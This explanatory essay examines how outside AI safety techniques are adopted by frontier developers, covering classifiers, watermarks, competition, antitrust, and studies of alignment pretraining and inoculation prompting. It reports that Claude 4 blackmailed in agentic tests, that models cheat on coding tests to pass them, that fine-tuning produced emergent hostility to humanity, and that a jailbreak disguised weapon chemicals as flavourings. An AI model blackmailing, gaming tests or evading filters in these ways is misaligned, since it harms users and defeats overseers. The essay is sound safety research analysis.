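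Some of the information is also dangerous. A model without refusal training might help with a cyberattack, and a list of a filter's weaknesses shows how to defeat it. Developers could remove such material from what they share, or let people read it only in a supervised room. They could also reserve it for groups with strong security, though this would favour large organisations.

All these precautions take staff time, which developers are already short of. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, so that each project doesn't need its own negotiations, and a single employee to deal with outsiders. They conclude that developers can probably manage the risks with methods familiar from other industries, but they don't estimate the resources this would require. Anthropic's pilot involved only three trusted groups and no access to the model's internals, but Anthropic still found it slow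 by its own standards and demanding to run.

Giving outsiders access may become less risky as models become more capable. One reply to Nardo argues that developers will have to rely less on trusting their own employees, and so will build internal tools that are safe even when an adversary uses them. Outsiders could then use the same tools, and if there were one outsider for every five employees with access, they needn't add much to the risk. This is plausible for fine-tuning and activations, which employees need every day. It is less plausible for training data, because the main worry there is that a competitor will learn what the data contains.

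Evaluators have an advantage in negotiating access to models because they offer developers something they already want. A favorable report from METR can reassure customers and governments, and European rules call for outside testing. The maker of an unproven technique asks for deeper access but can offer only a chance that the technique will work.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Outsiders' lack of access would matter much less if they could do nearly all safety work on older or open models, but some developers have argued that they can't. Anthropic has given the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for its existence, and Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Both companies have an interest in the claim, since it helps to justify building such models. It still has some merit, because a model too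 weak to plan a deception can't be used to test a defence against planned deception.

Much useful work has still come from weaker models. Researchers were using linear probes years before Gemini existed, and Li and colleagues developed their midtraining method on open models. François and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models performed nearly as well as the leading closed ones. They also point out that people who run their own model avoid unexpected updates, which can ruin a long experiment on a closed one.

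One analysis of 477 safety papers and posts, nearly all from the past few years, suggests that safety research seldom needs frontier models. The analysis used a language model to rate how much each main result depended on one. Only 13 results, or 2.7 per cent, were rated as needing a frontier model. About 64 per cent used older or smaller models or none at all, and in the remaining third a stronger model helped but was not necessary. The share that needed a frontier model was higher among the most cited work, at 7 per cent, and in research on control and monitoring, at 9 per cent.

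These figures are rough. When a person checked ten of the judgements, five were off by one step on a four-point scale, though none of the ten concerned a work that needed a frontier model. The sample also leaves out unpublished research inside the companies, which probably depends on frontier models more than anything outsiders write. Researchers without access choose projects they can finish without it, so the restrictions may partly explain a shortage of papers that need frontier models.

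The analysis also measured what it takes to establish a result, which is less than it takes to get a technique adopted. A group can correctly show on a small open model that a training method reduces deception, but the developer still needs to know whether the method works on its own model without side effects. Showing that a technique is ready to ship often requires frontier access, even though discovering it rarely does.

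An outsider can test a method on open models of several sizes without anyone's permission. If the benefit holds steady from the smallest model to the largest, a developer has some reason to expect it in a still larger model. If the benefit shrinks with each increase in size, the outsider has evidence that the method may not help the developer's larger models before the developer spends resources testing it.

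## When competition makes adoption costly

A developer with spare engineers, no prejudice against outsiders and good evidence that a technique works on its own model may still reject it because the safety cost is too high. This cost, often called the alignment tax, is the performance, speed, computing power, staff time or sales that the developer loses by using the technique. Some of these losses would be the same without rivals, but lost sales depend on competition, because customers who dislike a safeguard can switch only if another company sells a model without it.

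### What safeguards cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial data generated from plain-language rules about what Claude may discuss. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. The refusal figure is approximate because *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases it on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

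For a company that spent $1 billion a year running its models, the extra computing would cost $237 million. The 2025 paper described the filters as practically viable, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these costs had made the system less viable to deploy, and they set out to reduce them.

The original filters read requests and answers separately, so attackers could get past them by having Claude refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A filter that read both together stopped more attacks but needed 50 per cent more computing. The team then put a smaller filter in front of it, which checks every conversation using about a third of the large filter's computing and passes on about a tenth of them. Together, the two use 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 per cent, of the computing the large filter would need to check everything. The team later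 replaced the small filter with a probe, which reuses activations that Claude has already computed.

| Design | Extra computing |
|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 23.7% |
| One filter that reads both together | About 36% |
| A small filter, then a large one | About 7% |
| A probe, then a large filter combined with a probe | About 1% |

The two middle figures are rough because they come from multiplying the first by ratios that Cunningham and colleagues measured on slightly different systems. The final design flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations when the team ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything. In a million harmless conversations, that would mean at most about 500 refusals instead of 3,800. The final design was also harder to beat, as testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Part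 of what Anthropic spent to make these savings was staff time, and the paper has 29 authors, all Anthropic employees.

Techniques that change a model's weights can also make its answers worse. When OpenAI used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models in 2022, scores fell on several standard reading and translation tests, though mixing in some of the original training text greatly reduced the loss. Jailbreaks can lower scores too, which helps the defender. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised questions and answers using methods from two jailbreaks, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other.

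Even a technique that costs almost nothing to run can worry a developer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the hidden pattern that Claude leaves in its writing has a negligible effect on speed and adds no tokens. Google DeepMind, which invented the method, tested it on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in how often users gave answers a thumbs-up. Any commercial loss from such a watermark would come from customers who don't want their text marked.

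### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, North and South, are deciding whether to adopt the same safety technique. Each adoption is worth 2 to both companies because it reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. The technique costs its adopter 1 in computing and staff time. If only one company adopts it, that company loses sales worth 3 to its rival.

When both adopt, each gains 2 from its own adoption and 2 from the other's, and loses 1, for a total of 3. When only North adopts, North gets 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 and South gets 2 + 3 = 5.

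| | South adopts | South refuses |
|---|---|---|
| North adopts | 3 each | North −2, South 5 |
| North refuses | North 5, South −2 | 0 each |

North does better by refusing, whatever South does. If South adopts, North gets 5 by refusing and 3 by adopting, and if South refuses, North gets 0 by refusing and −2 by adopting. South faces the same choice, so neither adopts and each gets 0, although each would get 3 if both adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

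Without the lost sales, a lone adopter would get 1 and its rival 2. North would then do better by adopting, getting 3 instead of 2 if South adopts and 1 instead of 0 if South refuses. Adoption is the better choice whenever a lone adopter would lose less than 1 in sales. Making the technique cheaper to run wouldn't be enough, because even if it were free, a lone adopter would gain 2 in safety and lose 3 in sales, so neither company would adopt it. A fine of more than 2 for refusing would lead both to adopt.

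The game includes only the two companies. Most of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on the public, and a company that counted only its own share of that harm might refuse a technique even without competition. For instance, a company with no rivals still wouldn't pay 1 for a technique that was worth only 0.5 to it.

Real developers also make such decisions repeatedly and can respond to one another. Suppose North and South play the game every year, and each would permanently stop adopting the technique if the other stopped. A company that refused to adopt would get 5 this year and nothing afterwards, while one that kept adopting would get 3 every year. Both would keep adopting as long as they valued each year's result at least 40 per cent as much as the previous year's. But the threat works only if each company can tell whether the other still uses the technique, and rivals can't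 see most of what a developer does in training.

Finally, some safeguards appeal to customers, as monitors for coding agents may. A lone adopter then gains sales, and competition speeds up adoption.

### OpenAI's text watermark

A language model often has several equally good choices for its next word, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather, and the model normally uses a random number to pick one. With a watermark of the kind Claude uses, a secret key and the preceding few words determine that number instead. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the pattern. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this family of methods in 2022.

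OpenAI had a working watermark long before it released one. According to The Decoder (2024), the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had discussed the project for about two years and that the watermark had been ready for about one. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reports that internal documents described the watermark as 99.9 per cent effective on texts with enough new writing by ChatGPT.

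OpenAI's surveys from April 2023 help to explain the delay. People worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But 69 per cent of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't (figures from the Journal, quoted in Willison 2024). Willison pointed out that a determined cheat could use a different model, so a company that acted alone would lose customers without catching many cheats.

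The law changed on 2 August 2026, when the European Union's AI Act began requiring companies to make AI-generated content identifiable by machine. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Bristows. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed a code of practice on how to comply, and that companies that break the rules can be fined €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the game, these changes amount to a fine for refusing to adopt and some assurance that rivals will adopt too.

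Both companies then announced text watermarks within about two months. In August, Anthropic said it would use a version of Google DeepMind's published method and mark text everywhere, because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, introduced the company's own watermark in response to the Act. OpenAI planned to add it over the following weeks to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch it on for some models, but OpenAI chose not to make it a worldwide default, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

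OpenAI's test results suggest that the fear of false accusations was reasonable. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, the detector caught about 95 per cent of watermarked psychology passages of roughly 300 words, and about 80 per cent of those half as long. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in 300 words, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of the answers. The detector would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag nine. If the cheats changed a quarter of their words and detection fell to 17 per cent, it would catch 17 of them and still flag nine innocent students, more than a third of everyone flagged. OpenAI has limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because of such errors.

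Competition was therefore only one of several reasons for the delay. The survey also recorded what users said they would do, and many people who threaten to use a product less don't do so. But OpenAI had a working watermark for years before the EU required every provider to use one, and it still hasn't made the watermark standard where the law doesn't apply. The company says this is because it wants to learn from a regional launch.

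In a 2023 survey, OpenAI asked its users to imagine a situation close to the one Anthropic now faces outside Europe, where Anthropic applies a watermark and its largest rival doesn't by default. If Claude keeps its customers there, the survey probably overstated the danger of losing customers.

### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread without any legal pressure. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to define. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the robot's controller learned to get high scores from that model.

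OpenAI later applied the same procedure, which was meant to make models do what people want, to written answers. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed at the end of 2022, and human feedback became a standard part of post-training. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the method also helped make chatbots profitable, which led to more work on making models powerful. People still disagree about whether the method has made the world safer on balance.

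Human-feedback training is awkward to run, because the developer has to train a separate reward model and then have the language model generate fresh answers throughout the reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed how to do without both. Their method starts with the same pairs of answers and changes the model's weights to minimise

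−log σ(β × [log(*p*₁/*r*₁) − log(*p*₂/*r*₂)]).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the corresponding probabilities from a copy of the model frozen before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method discourages the model from drifting from the frozen copy. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the term in square brackets is 0 and σ is 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, σ rises to 0.8 and the quantity to be minimised falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

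The Stanford team tested the method on models with up to 6 billion weights, where it did about as well as reinforcement learning or better. Meta then used it to train its 2024 Llama 3 models, the largest of which had 405 billion weights. Meta reported that the method needed less computing than the usual reinforcement learning method and produced better results, especially at following instructions. Meta used it again for Llama 4 in 2025, so the method reached "kept", the top rung of the adoption ladder, at one large developer. OpenAI began offering it in late 2024 to customers fine-tuning its models. Makers of closed models seldom reveal whether they use it in their own training.

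An outside technique can therefore spread quickly from a university to much larger models when it saves money and improves the product. But direct preference optimisation is a less convincing example of a safety technique, because it trains a model towards whatever the chosen answers have in common. Depending on the examples, it can train a model to refuse to help poisoners or to flatter its users. Its success is weak evidence that developers will adopt a method whose only benefit is safety.

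Constitutional Classifiers fall between the watermark and preference training. They cost money and annoy some users, but Anthropic deployed safeguards of this kind in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes the whole package of protections as feasible for one company at reasonable cost, and says some other companies have introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Competition didn't prevent adoption here, perhaps because most customers never ask about such weapons and hardly notice the filters.

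### What the companies' policies say about rivals

Some developers have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

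The four conditions make the clause narrower than a promise to match the least careful rival. But OpenAI would judge whether they were met, and if a rival has already made a danger widespread, almost any further release can seem to add little to it. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

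Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The new version of its scaling policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this hasn't happened yet.

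According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers think that Anthropic broke its word, and some now see little value in any developer's promises. Anthropic replies that its old policy might have required protections that no company can provide alone. Its example is security against the most capable state hackers, which is currently impossible according to a report by the research organisation RAND. That is a good reason not to promise such security, but a weaker reason to reject the much cheaper techniques that most outside researchers offer.

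The July 2026 version also says that if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the same version, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can. A developer in either position has less to fear from acting, because it has a lead that allows some delay or rivals that face similar burdens.

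A further commitment, "general upleveling", matters more to outside researchers. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor is using a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Persuading Google or OpenAI to adopt a technique could therefore lead Anthropic to try to match it. But the commitment doesn't cover a technique that exists only in a university's paper, and it depends on competitors revealing enough about their safeguards for Anthropic to judge them.

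### Do developers hide safety methods from one another?

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that developers may have commercial reasons to keep safety methods to themselves, a practice it calls safety hoarding. A company might want to be known as the only safe supplier, or to be the first to comply when the law becomes stricter. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. Self-driving car companies seem to behave this way. In interviews for a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in that industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which made them reluctant to share crash data.

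In this game, a company does better by keeping a safeguard secret only if the safeguard attracts enough customers. If adopting it alone loses sales, the company wants rivals to adopt it too, because that would raise its own result from −2 to 3. If adopting it alone gained the company 3 in sales, its result would be 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, which is better than the 3 it would get by sharing the method. If it gained only 1, its result would be 2, so sharing would be better. A company is therefore unlikely both to reject a technique because it puts customers off and to hide it because it attracts them.

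Accounts differ on how freely AI developers publish their research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on risks to human survival is published, while Steven Adler, who has left the company, remembered resistance to publishing such work. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. An Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though not all of it was published.

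None of these accounts proves a commercial motive for withholding safety work in particular, and *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that ordinary reasons may explain most of the gaps. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have, and routine engineering may not seem worth a paper. Publishing some findings would also help attackers or speed up the development of more powerful models. The companies have still published several valuable methods in detail, including Anthropic's classifiers and the watermark that Anthropic adopted from Google DeepMind.

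Secrecy still hurts outsiders, whatever its cause. A university group may spend a year on a method a developer has already tried and abandoned, or avoid an important problem because it wrongly assumes the companies are working on it.

### Do outside techniques slow only careful developers?

Some people also argue that when regulation is weak, good outside safety research can backfire by leaving the most dangerous companies in the lead. Without regulation, adopting a technique is optional, and careful developers will adopt more techniques than reckless ones. If each technique slows its adopter down, the reckless developers will pull ahead. Their stronger models will then attract more investment and do more of the work of building the next models, which will widen the gap. People who accept this argument usually conclude that more of the field's money and talent should go into policy.

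The argument depends heavily on how much techniques slow their adopters. Over a year, a developer slowed by 1 per cent falls less than four days behind, while one slowed by 20 per cent falls more than ten weeks behind. Many techniques hardly affect the pace of research. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, take up computing while customers use the finished model. Research can also make careful developers faster by replacing a burdensome safeguard that they would have used anyway. Probes helped to cut the extra computing needed for Anthropic's filters to about 1 per cent, and the idea of a linear probe came from a university.

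Careful developers haven't obviously fallen behind so far. Anthropic scored highest when Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' written safety policies, and it also makes some of the most capable models. Written policies are an imperfect measure of care, and careful developers could still fall behind later if AI systems take over most of the research and a small delay begins to set a company back further. The concern about competition is most convincing for techniques that slow down research, such as long checks on every internal use of a new model. For those, a researcher may do more good by shortening the delay, or by helping to write a rule that applies to every developer, than by persuading the most careful company to adopt the technique.

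### Adopting a technique together

Developers could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to adopt a technique at the same time. An agreement should be easier to reach among five or six companies than among hundreds, and they already have a place to discuss it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to share information about safety. In March 2025 the four companies signed an agreement through the forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the public description doesn't appear to cover remedies, such as alignment or control techniques. The description also leaves unclear how binding the commitments are.

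Agreements between competitors can break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, discusses the hard case of a joint promise to pause development when a model shows dangerous abilities. Such a pause might greatly improve safety, but a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the classic offences under the Act.

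Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage even lawful cooperation. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines that described some kinds of collaboration between competitors as unlikely to cause legal trouble. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust action may have been the reason.

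Felstead proposes several remedies. The two agencies could issue new guidelines that protect good-faith safety research. Congress could extend a law that already shelters joint research. That law limits damages and ensures that courts apply the rule of reason, but it doesn't cover restrictions on output. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust rules. Developers can already ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance.

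When companies cooperate on an outside technique, the legal risk depends on what they agree to do. They could test it together, share the results and each decide separately whether to use it, which looks much like ordinary joint research. That would reduce each company's trial costs, but any of them could still refuse the technique and take customers from rivals that adopt it. A shared promise not to release any model without the technique would remove that incentive, but would look much more like a restriction on output.

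## Two techniques followed from paper to developer

There is little public evidence of what happens to most safety techniques between the paper that introduces them and the models that might use them. Two recent techniques are partial exceptions, because developers published enough for an outsider to see roughly how far each one was adopted and to make a reasonable guess at why. The first is training models on documents about well-behaved AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, with very different reported results. The second is inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has adopted. It means telling a model to misbehave during training so that it misbehaves less afterwards.

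### Documents about well-behaved AI

The internet has many stories about machines that lie, seize power or resist being shut down. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on such stories would learn to behave the same way. Their team came mainly from Geodesic Research, the universities of Cambridge and Oxford, and Britain's AI Security Institute. For *Alignment Pretraining*, they tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text.

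The team trained one model on ordinary internet text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, in the form of news articles, research papers, film plots and so on.

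The team then gave each model questions with one good answer and one bad one. In a typical question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents.

| Training text | Bad answers where documents matched the question | Bad answers on the other questions |
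|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked even on questions the documents hadn't covered. But a model that guessed at random would choose the bad answer half the time, so some of the ordinary model's bad answers may have been guesses.

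All four models then went through the same post-training, which included safety examples and direct preference optimisation. When the team also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI still gave bad answers less often than the ordinary model, 9 per cent of the time against 34 per cent. Oddly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily if the model was exposed to it early.

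The technique looked practical too. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training before post-training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try it on an existing model. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Each full training run took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about $40,000 at $2 an hour. A small research group can raise that much, but it could not afford to repeat the experiment on a frontier model.

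### OpenAI's disappointing result

In March 2026, OpenAI trained copies of its own model on these documents. The training changed the model's answers to questions like those in the original study, but the effect faded in more realistic tests. OpenAI trained one copy on good examples and another on bad ones, using 340 million tokens for each, about a sixteenth of what each model received in Tice and colleagues' main experiment.

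The good and bad documents led to clearly different scores on only two of the seven chat tests. The copy trained on good examples did better on a test that tempted the model to blackmail somebody, but the copy trained on bad examples did better on one that measured concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both copies scored at least as well as an untreated one on all seven tests. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by drawing the model's attention to the subject of alignment, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved. This fits Tice and colleagues' odd result with the bad documents.

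Bias against outsiders probably does not explain why the technique got no further. OpenAI's researchers chose to test an outside group's dataset and discussed their work with Kyle O'Brien, one of the dataset's makers. In their post, they called the results early and negative but remained enthusiastic about other versions of the idea. They were also well prepared to understand it, since the post's first author, Tomek Korbak, had led a 2023 study that trained models on text tagged as good or bad. Tice and colleagues cite that study as a forerunner of their own.

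Competition doesn't explain the outcome either, since the three copies showed no significant difference in general ability. The closed model mattered earlier, because Tice and colleagues couldn't have run this test themselves. Limited capacity may have influenced the test's design, since OpenAI tried only one set of documents, in one amount, and chose midtraining partly because it was the less risky stage. But the technique seems to have stalled mainly because it didn't work well enough in the test. None of the four explanations covers that, and it is probably a common reason for not adopting a technique.

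### What Anthropic did

Anthropic started from the blackmail it had found in tests of Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that nearly all of the model's safety training was on ordinary chats, whereas the tests had it working as an agent with tools. The model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining in this unfamiliar setting and continued the prompt as if it were a dramatic story. One clue was that the model behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

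Anthropic first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced bad behaviour, averaged over three tests, only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3 per cent, and a larger set brought it to about 1 per cent. But these examples resembled the tests, so the model might have learned only to pass them. Anthropic then tried chats in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a moral dilemma and Claude gave advice. These worked equally well with a 28th as much text, and Kutasov and colleagues thought this training was more likely to carry over to new situations.

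Anthropic also used Claude to write more than 300 million tokens of documents about its constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. It added fictional stories about admirable AI systems, including their reasons for acting as they did. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail. In an experimental model, the best combination of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

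The improvement lasted when the team gave a smaller Claude model further reinforcement learning. This was an easier test than OpenAI's in one respect, because the tasks were meant to make the model less harmful, while OpenAI's taught mathematics, coding and reasoning. Anthropic says it has applied the methods described in its post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which puts those methods on the top rung of the adoption ladder. Claude Opus 4.5 never resorted to blackmail or similar behaviour in these tests, but Anthropic had changed several parts of its safety training at once, so that result can't be credited to the documents alone.

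### How both results can be true

The two companies used about the same amount of text, so the difference in their results more likely comes from the training that followed. Documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples. If so, the benefit would have appeared during OpenAI's usual safety training, which it left out.

Li and colleagues' work supports this, because neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone worked nearly as well as the two together. In their second main model, the combination cut harmful behaviour from 54 to 7 per cent, while a strong version of fine-tuning alone cut it to 14 per cent. Midtraining also let the models reach the same standard with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples.

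The documents also differed in content. Tice and colleagues' documents were about many fictional AI systems, each making one decision. Anthropic's were largely about Claude and explained the principles behind its behaviour. Li and colleagues found that such explanations matter. With only a list of rules, one of their models misused the rules to justify harmful actions 20 per cent of the time. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2 per cent, while adding more detailed rules reduced it only to 12 per cent.

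The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Anthropic's main figure comes from a blackmail test, and blackmail was one of the few subjects on which good documents helped OpenAI's model too. The companies differ more on whether the benefit spreads to other behaviour. Anthropic saw improvement in a broader automated assessment, whereas OpenAI saw almost none in its agent tests.

A developer could settle much of this with six copies of one model. Two would get Tice and colleagues' documents, two would get documents like Anthropic's, and two would get neither. One copy in each pair would then go through normal safety training before the tests. If both sets of documents helped only when safety training followed, OpenAI's result would mostly be due to skipping that training. If the documents like Anthropic's helped and the others didn't, the documents' contents would matter more. Until someone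 runs such an experiment, OpenAI's test is good evidence against one version of the technique but only weak evidence against the general idea.

### Where Anthropic's method came from

Anthropic was using its new methods before the paper by Tice and colleagues existed. Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write their test questions, and Opus 4.5 was the first production model to which Anthropic applied those methods. The dates therefore rule out an account in which a small research group had an idea that OpenAI tried and Anthropic adopted. They also mean that Anthropic's decision to write its own documents can't be evidence of bias against the group's documents.

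Kutasov and colleagues trace their method to earlier work at Anthropic, in which researchers deliberately gave models flaws so that others could practise finding them. They also cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that documents teach a model new facts better than chats do. Anthropic seems to have combined these tools with its own diagnosis of the blackmail problem.

The wider idea was shared, however. Samuel Bowman co-wrote both Anthropic's post and Korbak's 2023 study. In 2025 Alex Turner had warned of "self-fulfilling misalignment", the possibility that writing about dangerous AI helps to produce it, and Tice and colleagues took the term from him. A researcher at Anthropic could have absorbed the idea from any of these sources, or from a conversation, without remembering which. Anthropic's method is best described as developed in-house from ideas that people inside and outside the companies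 had been discussing for years.

Li and colleagues' paper makes the origins even harder to trace. It came out three days before Anthropic's post and describes a very similar method. Three of its five authors, including Kutasov, also worked on the post, and the other two were Anthropic fellows, which made them partial insiders. It is unclear from the paper whether Anthropic uses this particular version in its products. Anthropic had already been training production models on such documents for months when the paper came out, but a reader could easily mistake the fellows' work for the source of the production method.

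### Telling a model to misbehave

Inoculation prompting deals with flawed training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on answers to coding problems, and some of the answers are cheats. For example, one problem might be to write a function that finds the smallest prime factor of any given number, where the only test checks that the function returns 2 for 10. A function that always returns 2 would pass without solving the problem. A model trained on enough answers like this will learn to cheat on other problems.

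The developer could try to remove the cheats, but this is expensive and some are hard to spot. With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the answers as they are and adds an instruction to the questions saying that the code should work only on the test provided. After training, the developer drops the instruction, and the model cheats less than if it had been trained on the original questions.

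Suppose the model can give only two answers, an honest one and a cheat, and the training data contains the cheat. Training pushes the model towards cheating with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that it would have cheated anyway. If *p* is 1 per cent with an ordinary question, the push is 0.99. If the added instruction raises *p* to 90 per cent, the push is only 0.1. Training then changes the model's general habits much less, because the model was already likely to do what the data shows.

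Two groups published papers on the technique in October 2025 under the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on four bad habits in small open-weight models. In the coding experiment, they trained a model entirely on cheating answers. With two of the four instructions tested, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training, apparently because it had learned useful things about code without learning to cheat. The technique also reduced flattery in a mathematics tutor, rudeness in replies to online posts, and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

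*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. Its simplest experiment trained the model on mathematical answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

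Tan and colleagues also studied a more worrying problem called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as code with hidden security flaws, may begin to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by expressing hostility to humanity. They produced this effect with three different sets of training data. In all three cases, telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the wider bad behaviour, though the model still learned the narrow habit.

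Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with the prompt "You are Bob." This prompt protected the model against picking up Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. A similar experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. Overall, the results suggest that a prompt works only if it makes the model expect the unwanted behaviour.

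### The side effects

Both groups found that prompts can still bring out the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more likely to misbehave when asked to. One of the two also became more likely to follow harmful instructions in general. Tan and colleagues could still bring out the unwanted behaviour with various prompts, including one about code that didn't ask for anything harmful. A model may therefore look safe in ordinary tests but behave badly when a user's harmless prompt happens to trigger the behaviour.

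The wording of the instruction can matter in ways that are hard to predict. In the experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that produces the most misbehaviour before training, since this usually predicted how well it would protect the model. The rule wasn't reliable, and it doesn't help with a bad habit the developer doesn't know about. In some of their experiments, the protection also weakened as training went on.

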